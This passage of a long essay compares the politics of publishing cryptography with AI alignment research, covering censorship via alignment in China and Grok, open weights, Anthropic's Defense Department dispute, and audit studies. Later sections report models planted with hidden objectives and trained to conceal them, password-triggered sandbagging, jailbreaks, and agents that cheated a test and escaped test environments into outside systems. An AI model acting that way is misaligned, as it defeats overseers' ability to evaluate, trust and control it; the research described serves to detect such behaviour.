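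Timing favours the state as well. Chinese officials bought facial recognition within months of a protest, when they knew what they wanted it for. An ordinary person may not see the need for encryption until somebody has read their messages, and encrypting later messages won't make those secret again.

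## Documented uses of alignment methods: does open publication carry over?

Publishing public-key cryptography helped citizens for three reasons. Outsiders could look for flaws, as they later did with SIKE before it could become a standard. The knowledge crossed borders, so no government could take it back. And anyone with a computer could use the cryptography without a licence or a company's help.

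Alignment researchers also publish a great deal, and anyone can download the papers describing the main methods. But a method has no effect until someone applies it to a model, and few people have a model worth applying it to.

### Who gains when outsiders find a flaw

Researchers outside the AI companies regularly find ways around alignment methods. One way is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that a model answers a question its developer trained it to refuse. Ball and Hackemann describe an arms race in which published attacks have pushed researchers to make their methods more robust. This looks a lot like cryptographers attacking one another's ciphers.

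But different people gain from the repair. Replacing a broken cipher with a better one protects its users from eavesdroppers, whereas blocking a published jailbreak gives the developer firmer control over what users can get from the model. Most people would welcome that control if the user was asking how to make a nerve agent, but a user asking about the Tiananmen Square massacre has lost a way of getting an answer. Ball and Hackemann mention the view that jailbreaks are therefore a kind of "freedom insurance", like the software that gets around China's website blocks. On that view, publishing a jailbreak helps users only until the developer reads about it and blocks it.

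Outsiders also learn less from a published alignment method than from a published cipher. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*). Modern ciphers follow this principle, so anyone who reads the description of AES knows exactly what it does to a message. A description of reinforcement learning from human feedback explains how to train a model on people's preferences, but not which answers a particular company rewarded. An overseer would most want to know which answers were rewarded, but companies often keep this secret.

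### Methods that cross borders

Alignment methods have spread across borders as easily as cryptography did. American and British laboratories published most of the standard ones, and Chinese companies use them. In 2024 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that needs less computing power than the usual one, and developers outside China adopted it.

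The method's purpose depends entirely on its user, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question about Beijing in June 1989. Two describe the killings, one is vague and one is a refusal. A second model, trained to predict what historians prefer, gives them 8, 8, 4 and 0 points. The average is 5, so their relative scores are +3, +3, −1 and −5. Training makes answers with positive relative scores more likely and the others less likely. The usual version also divides by how widely the scores vary. If a censor trains the second model instead, it might give the same answers 0, 0, 4 and 8 points. The average is then 3, the relative scores are −3, −3, +1 and +5, and the same procedure teaches the first model to refuse.

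Censorship can even spread to other countries without anyone applying an alignment method. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when prompted in simplified Chinese. The developers probably didn't intend this. Their models learned from Chinese text that the government had already shaped.

### What it takes to use a published method

Tim Jenkin could use what he learned about cryptography on a computer in a safe house. Ball and Hackemann's comparison of the three points at which developers shape a model shows how much more an alignment method requires:

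| | Filtering data before training | Further training | Controls on a running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's parameters | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of changing it | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

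A developer has access to everything in the table, and a government can order the developer to use it. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot can add their own instructions but can't remove the hidden ones or see what the developer filtered out.

The cost of building a leading model also keeps most people out. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, or 8 to 43 over three years, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such systems. Smaller models run on a laptop, and a competent programmer can retrain one cheaply, but controlling a small model doesn't change the one everybody else uses.

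The published methods are available to everyone, but they are most useful to those who already have a powerful model, much as the computer vision research mostly helped people who owned cameras.

### China's test questions

The best-documented state use is in China. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens national unity or the government's authority. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 press report that the regulator enforces these rules by requiring each company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether its model gives "safe" answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused reportedly concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

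The written rules require fewer questions. TC260-003, a Chinese technical standard from 2024, sets minimums of 2,000 test questions and 500 questions that a model should refuse. Officials may ask for the larger numbers in private, or companies may prepare extra questions to be safe.

Another requirement in the standard supports Ball and Hackemann's argument better than the large numbers do. A company must also prepare at least 500 questions that its model should answer, on subjects that include Chinese history and the political system. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions but no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones. A filter that blocks every mention of politics would fail, because the model has to distinguish approved questions about history from forbidden ones. Better alignment methods make that easier.

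Chinese companies intervene at all three points in the table. They use keyword lists to remove forbidden material from the training data, and the Communist Party's main newspaper has compiled a "mainstream values corpus" for them to train on. They also train models to refuse, and they filter the output. *Financial Times* journalists saw a model called Yi-large produce an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, so the earlier measures had not fully worked.

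### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the main example of private use. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked, on subjects such as left-wing violence and falling birth rates, and the answers soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions.

Ball and Hackemann go further and say that Musk's side purposely realigned Grok to promote claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In May 2025 Grok brought up the subject in reply to unrelated questions. But xAI said somebody had changed Grok's hidden instructions without authorisation, and it began publishing those instructions. Outsiders can't tell whether that explanation is complete, so the public evidence doesn't establish that Musk's side did this on purpose.

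The evidence of a general shift is better. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok in 2025 and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right, though some on social issues had moved to the left. Musk's control was also clumsy. After an update added an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, Grok praised Hitler and xAI apologised. Someone who wanted to influence opinion quietly would avoid such publicity, and might use further training instead of a blunt instruction.

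### Would secrecy have prevented this?

These cases show that states and companies use alignment methods to control what people can read. They can't show whether keeping the methods secret would have stopped anyone, because nobody can observe what the Chinese regulator or Musk would have done without them.

Some of the methods would fairly clearly have been used even if alignment research had not been published. Chinese internet companies were using keyword lists long before language models existed. Hidden instructions are ordinary sentences that anyone who runs a chatbot would quickly think of, so no researcher could have kept Musk from using them.

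Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a better candidate. Researchers spent years making it reliable, and without it Chinese companies might have struggled to satisfy the regulator, so secrecy could have delayed them. But every competitor would have learned from ChatGPT's success in late 2022 that some such method existed. DeepSeek's later work suggests that Chinese researchers could have found one, just as outsiders discovered public-key cryptography despite GCHQ's secrecy.

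Even a successful delay might not have given Chinese users more freedom. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments have other means of censorship, including bans. China already keeps out the main Western chatbots. If Chinese companies had been unable to control their models well enough, the government might have allowed fewer of them or required cruder filters.

There is also no way to calculate how common misuse is. Journalists found these cases partly because the models behaved strangely. A model that slightly favours its owner's opinions on a few subjects might never attract attention.

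### Should researchers keep alignment methods to themselves?

Some people who worry about AI safety think researchers should publish less. They describe an "alignment trap", in which each success at making AI controllable also makes it a better tool for anyone seeking power. They argue that obedient machines free rulers from depending on people, and that better alignment also speeds up development because customers and investors prefer AI that does as it is told. They also argue that if several rivals have similar systems, the one most determined to seize control may have an advantage. Many people already accept that some research on making AI more capable should stay private, and by this argument so should some research on making it safe.

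It doesn't easily follow that alignment research should be kept private. AI developers do much of the research, so secrecy would leave the methods with the companies that control the strongest systems and with any government that can compel those companies. GCHQ's secrecy had a similar effect, since it kept public-key cryptography from everyone except the state. A developer without good alignment methods might also release its system anyway, leaving nobody in proper control of it.

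Secrecy makes more sense for a method that makes a model obey any instruction, which mainly helps whoever controls the model, than for one that reveals hidden instructions in somebody else's model. The second kind of method helps overseers, so it would be perverse to keep it from them.

#### The case against obscurity

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether hiding how a system works protects it. Hall and colleagues admit that it can, since an attacker first has to find out how the system works, but they object to relying on secrecy. A company that does so may feel safer than it is, and outsiders who might have found the system's weaknesses don't get the chance.

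Security researchers don't generally publish everything at once either. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then tells the public. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers can learn from this. They also cite the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws found.

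This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine a company's safeguards. It helps less in deciding whether to publish a new alignment method, because coordinated disclosure depends on the company wanting to fix the problem. If a chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square because its owner trained it to, the owner does not consider the refusal a flaw.

#### When disclosure helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that the effect of publishing depends on what attackers and defenders can each do with the knowledge. For attackers, it matters whether they would have got it anyway and whether they have the skill and resources to apply it. For defenders, it matters whether a solution exists, whether publication helps them find it, and how easily the solution can spread.

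Publishing software flaws often does well on this test because attackers may find a flaw on their own, somebody can usually repair it, and an update can reach millions of machines overnight. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same is true of their field. For example, if a paper makes convincing propaganda easier to produce, a software update can't protect people from that propaganda.

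The case for open publication carries over only partly to alignment methods. A censor with a model can apply a newly published method immediately, though a well-funded censor might have found it anyway. The people it censors need a different model, or a way to notice what theirs leaves out. Ball and Hackemann propose competition between providers for the first need, and independent tests for suppressed information and political bias for the second. Both defences take time, and a government can ban competing providers.

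But publication also helps outsiders recognize alignment methods in use. Ball and Hackemann could match these methods to cases of censorship only because other researchers had explained how they work. Their remedies include better education for users and more honesty from researchers about how others might misuse their work, but not secrecy.

The case for publishing is strongest for research that helps people detect manipulation. It is weaker for methods that only the owner of a large model can use, but keeping those methods secret would do little good while the owners are also the ones inventing them.

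### Open weights as a form of publication

Another view is that the dispute should focus on the release of model weights, which affects the balance of power more than any paper does. A paper gives a method to people who already have a model, whereas open weights give people the model itself. They can run it on their own machines, where its developer can't see their questions, change its behaviour or switch it off.

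DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and users soon found that it avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The following month an American company, Perplexity, released a version retrained to answer questions on about 300 such subjects. Perplexity used the same kind of further training that had taught the model to refuse. Researchers later found that some refusals returned when they compressed a version of the model to run on smaller machines. Retraining also can't easily restore facts that a developer removed before the original training. Still, nobody outside OpenAI could have made even this partial repair to ChatGPT, because its weights were not public.

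Open weights also protect users from having a model taken away. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A copy of an open model would have kept working, much as PGP kept working on machines abroad while American officials investigated its author.

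The comparison with PGP has limits. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about 44 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Open models also soon fall behind, so their users depend on companies to release new ones, whereas AES has protected messages since 2001 without needing replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that Chinese companies now lead in releasing open models, so people who want independence from American companies often start with a model made under China's censorship rules.

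People who can remove censorship from a model can remove its safeguards in the same way. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading closed models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 also did not take full control of the software in any of 41 harder tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Open models therefore give attackers less help than the best closed ones would, but no one can withdraw that help once the weights are published.

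### Who employs the researchers

Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA worked at universities, which could defend them when the government objected. The government still had some influence over them, as Adleman's dispute over NSA funding showed. Rogaway later looked at papers from the main American cryptography conference that acknowledged outside funding from the United States. The share naming the Defense Department as a source rose from under 15 per cent in 2000 to 2010 to 65 per cent in 2012 to 2015. He thought this money affected what people chose to study, even when nobody told them what to write.

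Alignment researchers often depend directly on the companies whose power is in question. Ball and Hackemann cite seven papers for the main methods of further training, from reinforcement learning from human feedback to newer methods that use written principles. All seven came wholly or mainly from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This is partly because only those companies had the models and the computing power, whereas a university cryptographer in 1976 needed little more than paper to invent a key exchange.

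An employer can also decide what its staff publish, and when. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position. University researchers have more freedom to write, but they can study commercial models only through the access that companies sell or grant. Hall and colleagues note that unclear company policies still leave outside researchers at risk when they report problems.

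Independence doesn't guarantee that researchers will think about power. Rogaway complained that academic cryptographers with secure jobs mostly ignored it. Ball and Hackemann, who work in Munich, make a similar complaint about their own field. They cite a study of the ethical statements that a major AI conference required with papers in 2020. The study found that most statements were superficial and dwelt on the benefits. The 2026 guidelines of ICML, the conference that accepted their paper, still let many authors use a standard sentence instead of discussing the consequences of their work.

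Employment doesn't always keep people quiet either. In March 2026, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor of both companies, in a dispute with the US government over what Anthropic's models could be used for.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The facts of the dispute come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin lists what neither side contests. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had its own version of the model with fewer restrictions than the public one. Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber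 operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use a wartime production law to force it to serve without the restrictions.

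Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

#### Two courts, two statutes

The government made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She pointed out that a senior defence official had written to Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, "I think we are very close here." She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

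On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers a risk from "any person", which the majority took to include a supplier with no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, because it thought the government had acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law as well, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

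The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incident. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Judge Lin saw no sign of malice or even carelessness. The appeals court counted the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail to cooperate during a military operation.

Judge Lin's injunction against the first designation doesn't affect the second, so the department can still make contractors remove Claude from its contracts. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that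 the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

#### How much protection a company can give

Anthropic risked losing a great deal of business to defend a limit on domestic surveillance that Congress had not imposed. But its restrictions protected Americans, but not foreigners, from mass surveillance, and they were only promises in a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't see how the department uses the model, can't change it or shut it down once it is deployed, and can't enforce the limits by technical means. Signal is in a stronger position when a government asks for messages, because it never had the keys to decrypt them.

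Others object to any company having this role. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank allied with the Trump administration, argues that a supplier of critical technology shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. But the law may allow too much when it is older than the technology, as Amodei said about surveillance. Both points are reasonable, and legislators could address them by deciding which uses to permit.

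The appeals court's reasoning may affect companies other than Anthropic. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's copy of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Every developer trains its models and uses alignment training to teach them to refuse. If a government can exclude a supplier because a model might refuse, companies that want military contracts have a reason to build models that obey the customer.

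Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break.

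## Theory and audit experiments: does the defender's advantage carry over?

The Defense Department had its own copy of Claude, and a court still accepted that Anthropic's role in training the model made the company a security risk. A customer who sees only the model's answers has much less information for judging that risk.

Encryption favors the person who wants protection. Alice can pick a key in an instant, but anyone who wants to read her messages without it faces a hopeless search. A hosted AI system, which runs on the developer's computers, instead favors the developer, who decides how the model should answer and trains it accordingly. Users and citizens have the harder task of working out what the developer decided from the answers alone.

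### Who has to search

The arithmetic that protects Alice can work against a user. Suppose a developer trains a model to give slanted answers only when a message contains a certain sequence of four words. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000⁴ = 1.6 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences, more than twice the number of DES keys. The developer only has to remember the right one. Adding a fifth word takes the developer almost no effort and gives the user 20,000 times as many sequences to search.

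In practice the user is usually better off than that. A model may also react to similar phrases, and an auditor who can read the training data may find the words there. A developer who wants to influence many people has to slant answers on something many people ask about. If the slant appears in one conversation in a thousand, an auditor who samples about 3,000 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Recognising it is harder, since one slightly slanted answer looks much like any other.

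Cryptographers can build on problems they have good reason to think are hard, such as the discrete logarithm problem, but nobody knows of a hard problem that a developer would have to solve to deceive an auditor. Existing theory favours the developer, since researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model a trainer can plant changes that no practical test will detect.

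Encryption's advantage also rests on assumptions, some of which are now in doubt. At the start of December 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, described a joint statement by the NSA and other American agencies on recent advances in cryptography. The government and companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft were urging a rapid move to methods that withstand quantum computers. He thought the situation was still unclear. But cryptographers already have replacements such as ML-KEM, whereas auditors of AI models have no comparable alternative.

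Auditors do benefit from a popular model's millions of users, because only one of them has to notice something odd and publish it, as happened with Grok. This works less well if the model behaves differently with different users.

### Looking for planted behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model exploited flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, it had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers had also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

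Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing. Those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would.

This fits the idea that access matters, but a single team's failure is weak evidence, and the teams differed in their members as well as their access. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws, so a team that searched it could find a strong clue. A company with something to hide would be unlikely to hand over such documents.

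#### Models that underperform on purpose

A second game gave the people hiding the behaviour more freedom to fool the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, examined models that do worse on tests than they could. This behaviour, called sandbagging, could make a dangerous model look safe.

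One team of three or four people prepared five models for a second team of similar size to audit. Two of the models were sandbaggers, which underperformed on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The other three were honest. The first team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors, who then tried to identify the sandbaggers.

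The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. This was the same score they would have got by accusing every model, and one lower than if they had accused none.

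The sandbaggers were hard to spot because their makers had trained them to imitate a model that really was weaker, so their mistakes looked natural. Detectors that read the models' internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests. But the odd habits also triggered the detectors, and the auditors couldn't tell which alarms to trust.

Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test, but some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may be good enough for someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model is, because they can remove the weakness without knowing whether it was deliberate. The method is less useful against political slant, because people disagree about what an unslanted answer about a politician looks like.

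#### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, so they could repeat each audit many times. They gave each version of an open model one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation.

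The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and listed ten suspicions. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools:

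| What the agent could do | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Also have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Also supply the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also adjust the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last tool made things worse because the adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

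One case shows why it is useful to have the model write the user's messages. Some models praised whatever Anthropic researchers showed them and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with them, because it had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. But when the models wrote the user's messages, the invented users kept claiming a connection with Anthropic. The agent then tested how the models treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

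How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of the easiest group and 22.2 per cent of the hardest. The researchers had trained the hardest models on example conversations and then explicitly penalised them for giving the behaviour away, which any developer could also do. For these models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chatting.

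### How much access helps

In this experiment the most successful tools only sent text to the models and read what came back. The agent's "query-only" access was still better than what most of the public has. A commercial service normally decides where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, so customers can't make the model write the user's part or continue raw text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a public chatbot would give outsiders enough access.

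Tools that read or changed the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with invented documents and the weaker method of concealment. On models with the stronger method, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One problem was that the agent misread good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even when Anthropic released it in 2025, so a stronger one would probably do better.

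Access to more than the finished model seems to help more reliably. In the first game, the successful teams had the training data. In the sandbagging game, retraining exposed a sandbagger that the auditors had missed. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Julian Minder and others, who compared models' internal activity before and after a round of training. Given the comparison, an AI agent could infer what the training had been about much better than by asking questions. But the method requires a copy of the model from before the training, which usually only the developer has.

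A company that hosts a model can also see the auditor's questions. It could answer them with a different model from the one its customers use, and an auditor with no other access would have trouble noticing.

#### What planted behaviour can show

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know the correct answer, so they can measure how often auditors find it. Failures are especially informative. A few people with an open model and a modest budget deceived auditors who were looking for sandbagging, so there is little reason to expect similar auditors to catch a large developer that is trying to deceive them.

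Success is harder to interpret. The researchers added each behaviour to a finished model in a short burst of training, which may leave clearer traces than a preference that developed throughout training. Every model in *AuditBench* also had something to find, whereas real auditors don't know whether anything is wrong. The sandbagging game did include honest models, and it showed how easily auditors accuse them.

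The bias can also make detection look too hard. Taylor and colleagues point out that directly training a model to underperform represents a malicious developer, and may produce a better disguise than an accident of training would. Their results may therefore be too pessimistic about models that nobody meant to corrupt. Their game also had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five easier ones from a practice round, so we can't infer a general detection rate from it.

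Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, sees a similar problem in tests of real models. He told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from the results beyond the specific settings tested.

### What the September commitments have produced

Real auditors also depend on the access a company gives them. The leading American developers promised more access after security incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

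On 12 September Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 29 September executives of both companies and of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies had already formed a joint business group in December 2025. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody embedded in an AI company should have other major business dealings with it.

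A second arrangement is more independent. In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legal advice and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the removals were justified. Anthropic compares this with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't choose to remove them.

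Much of what evaluators have published since September comes from work that began earlier. On 5 November METR reported on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It found the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this work was separate from the pledge.

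In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could help others develop AI faster. That concern is reasonable and resembles the NSA's argument for keeping differential cryptanalysis secret. But removing the evidence leaves readers in much the same position as readers of the Senate's short summary on DES in 1978. They know what some well-informed people concluded, but must take most of the reasons on trust.

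METR did use its access to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed a threshold Anthropic had set for itself as an early warning. The pledges explain little of this frankness, because METR (2026) had already concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

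#### OpenAI

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, before Altman's promise. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers hadn't checked the fixes. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The researchers weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

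In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, the dismissals have weakened employees' willingness to talk, a check that doesn't depend on any audit.

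On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning and test its monitoring.
- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
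- Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The access is real but limited. Apollo's six researchers have four months and will publish two reports. They can't publish something an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Transluce has six weeks and can't tell the public what it finds about models that only OpenAI uses, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise, partly because none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

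Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and objects that OpenAI can often choose which staff the assessors talk to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the agreements' terms support much of its criticism.

These assessments mostly test whether a model might act against its developer's wishes. A model designed to favour its developer's political interests could easily pass, because it would be doing what the developer intended. To protect users against the developer, an evaluator would also have to examine the developer's intentions.

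### Three AI designs and their cryptographic counterparts

The three questions used earlier to judge encryption tools also work for AI if "who holds the key?" becomes "who decides how the system behaves?" The table applies them to three ways of supplying an AI assistant and lists the closest cryptographic counterpart below each one.

| Design | Who holds the key, or decides the behaviour? | Whom do people have to trust? | Can one person use it without permission? |
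|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant trained to follow instructions | The developer | The developer and any government able to compel it | No |
| *Counterpart: copy protection* | The seller, inside the customer's device | The seller | No |
| Hosted assistant with a published specification and outside audits | The developer, which has stated its intentions | The developer and the auditor | No, and the auditor needs permission too |
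| *Counterpart: a messaging company's key directory with public checks* | The users hold the secret keys, but the company runs the directory | The software makers and whoever monitors the directory | Partly: an app can check its own user's entry, but the company has to run the service |
| Assistant on a person's own machine | The person, starting from a model that somebody else trained | Whoever trained the model | Yes, after downloading it |
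| *Counterpart: PGP* | The people communicating | The makers of the software and whoever vouches for the public keys | Yes, if the other person has it too |

Training a hosted assistant to follow instructions makes it more useful to customers, but as with a copy-protected film, they get the benefit on the seller's terms. The same training makes the assistant obey both the developer and the user, and when their instructions conflict, the developer's normally take priority. Unlike copy protection, an assistant can also influence its users' opinions.

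OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. Outsiders can use these to hold the companies to account, roughly as they can use public checks on a key directory. If a messaging company gives Alice a false key for Bob, his app can detect this by checking whether it exactly matches the real one. But an auditor has to use judgement to decide whether a model's answer about abortion was "fair", and the company can dispute that judgement.

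The third pair looks closest because nobody can change or switch off either program remotely. But a competent programmer can read PGP's source code and see what it does, while nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. Developers who publish the parameters also usually withhold the training data. In *AuditBench*, the researchers had the parameters of the models with hidden behaviours, and most audits that used ordinary chat still failed.

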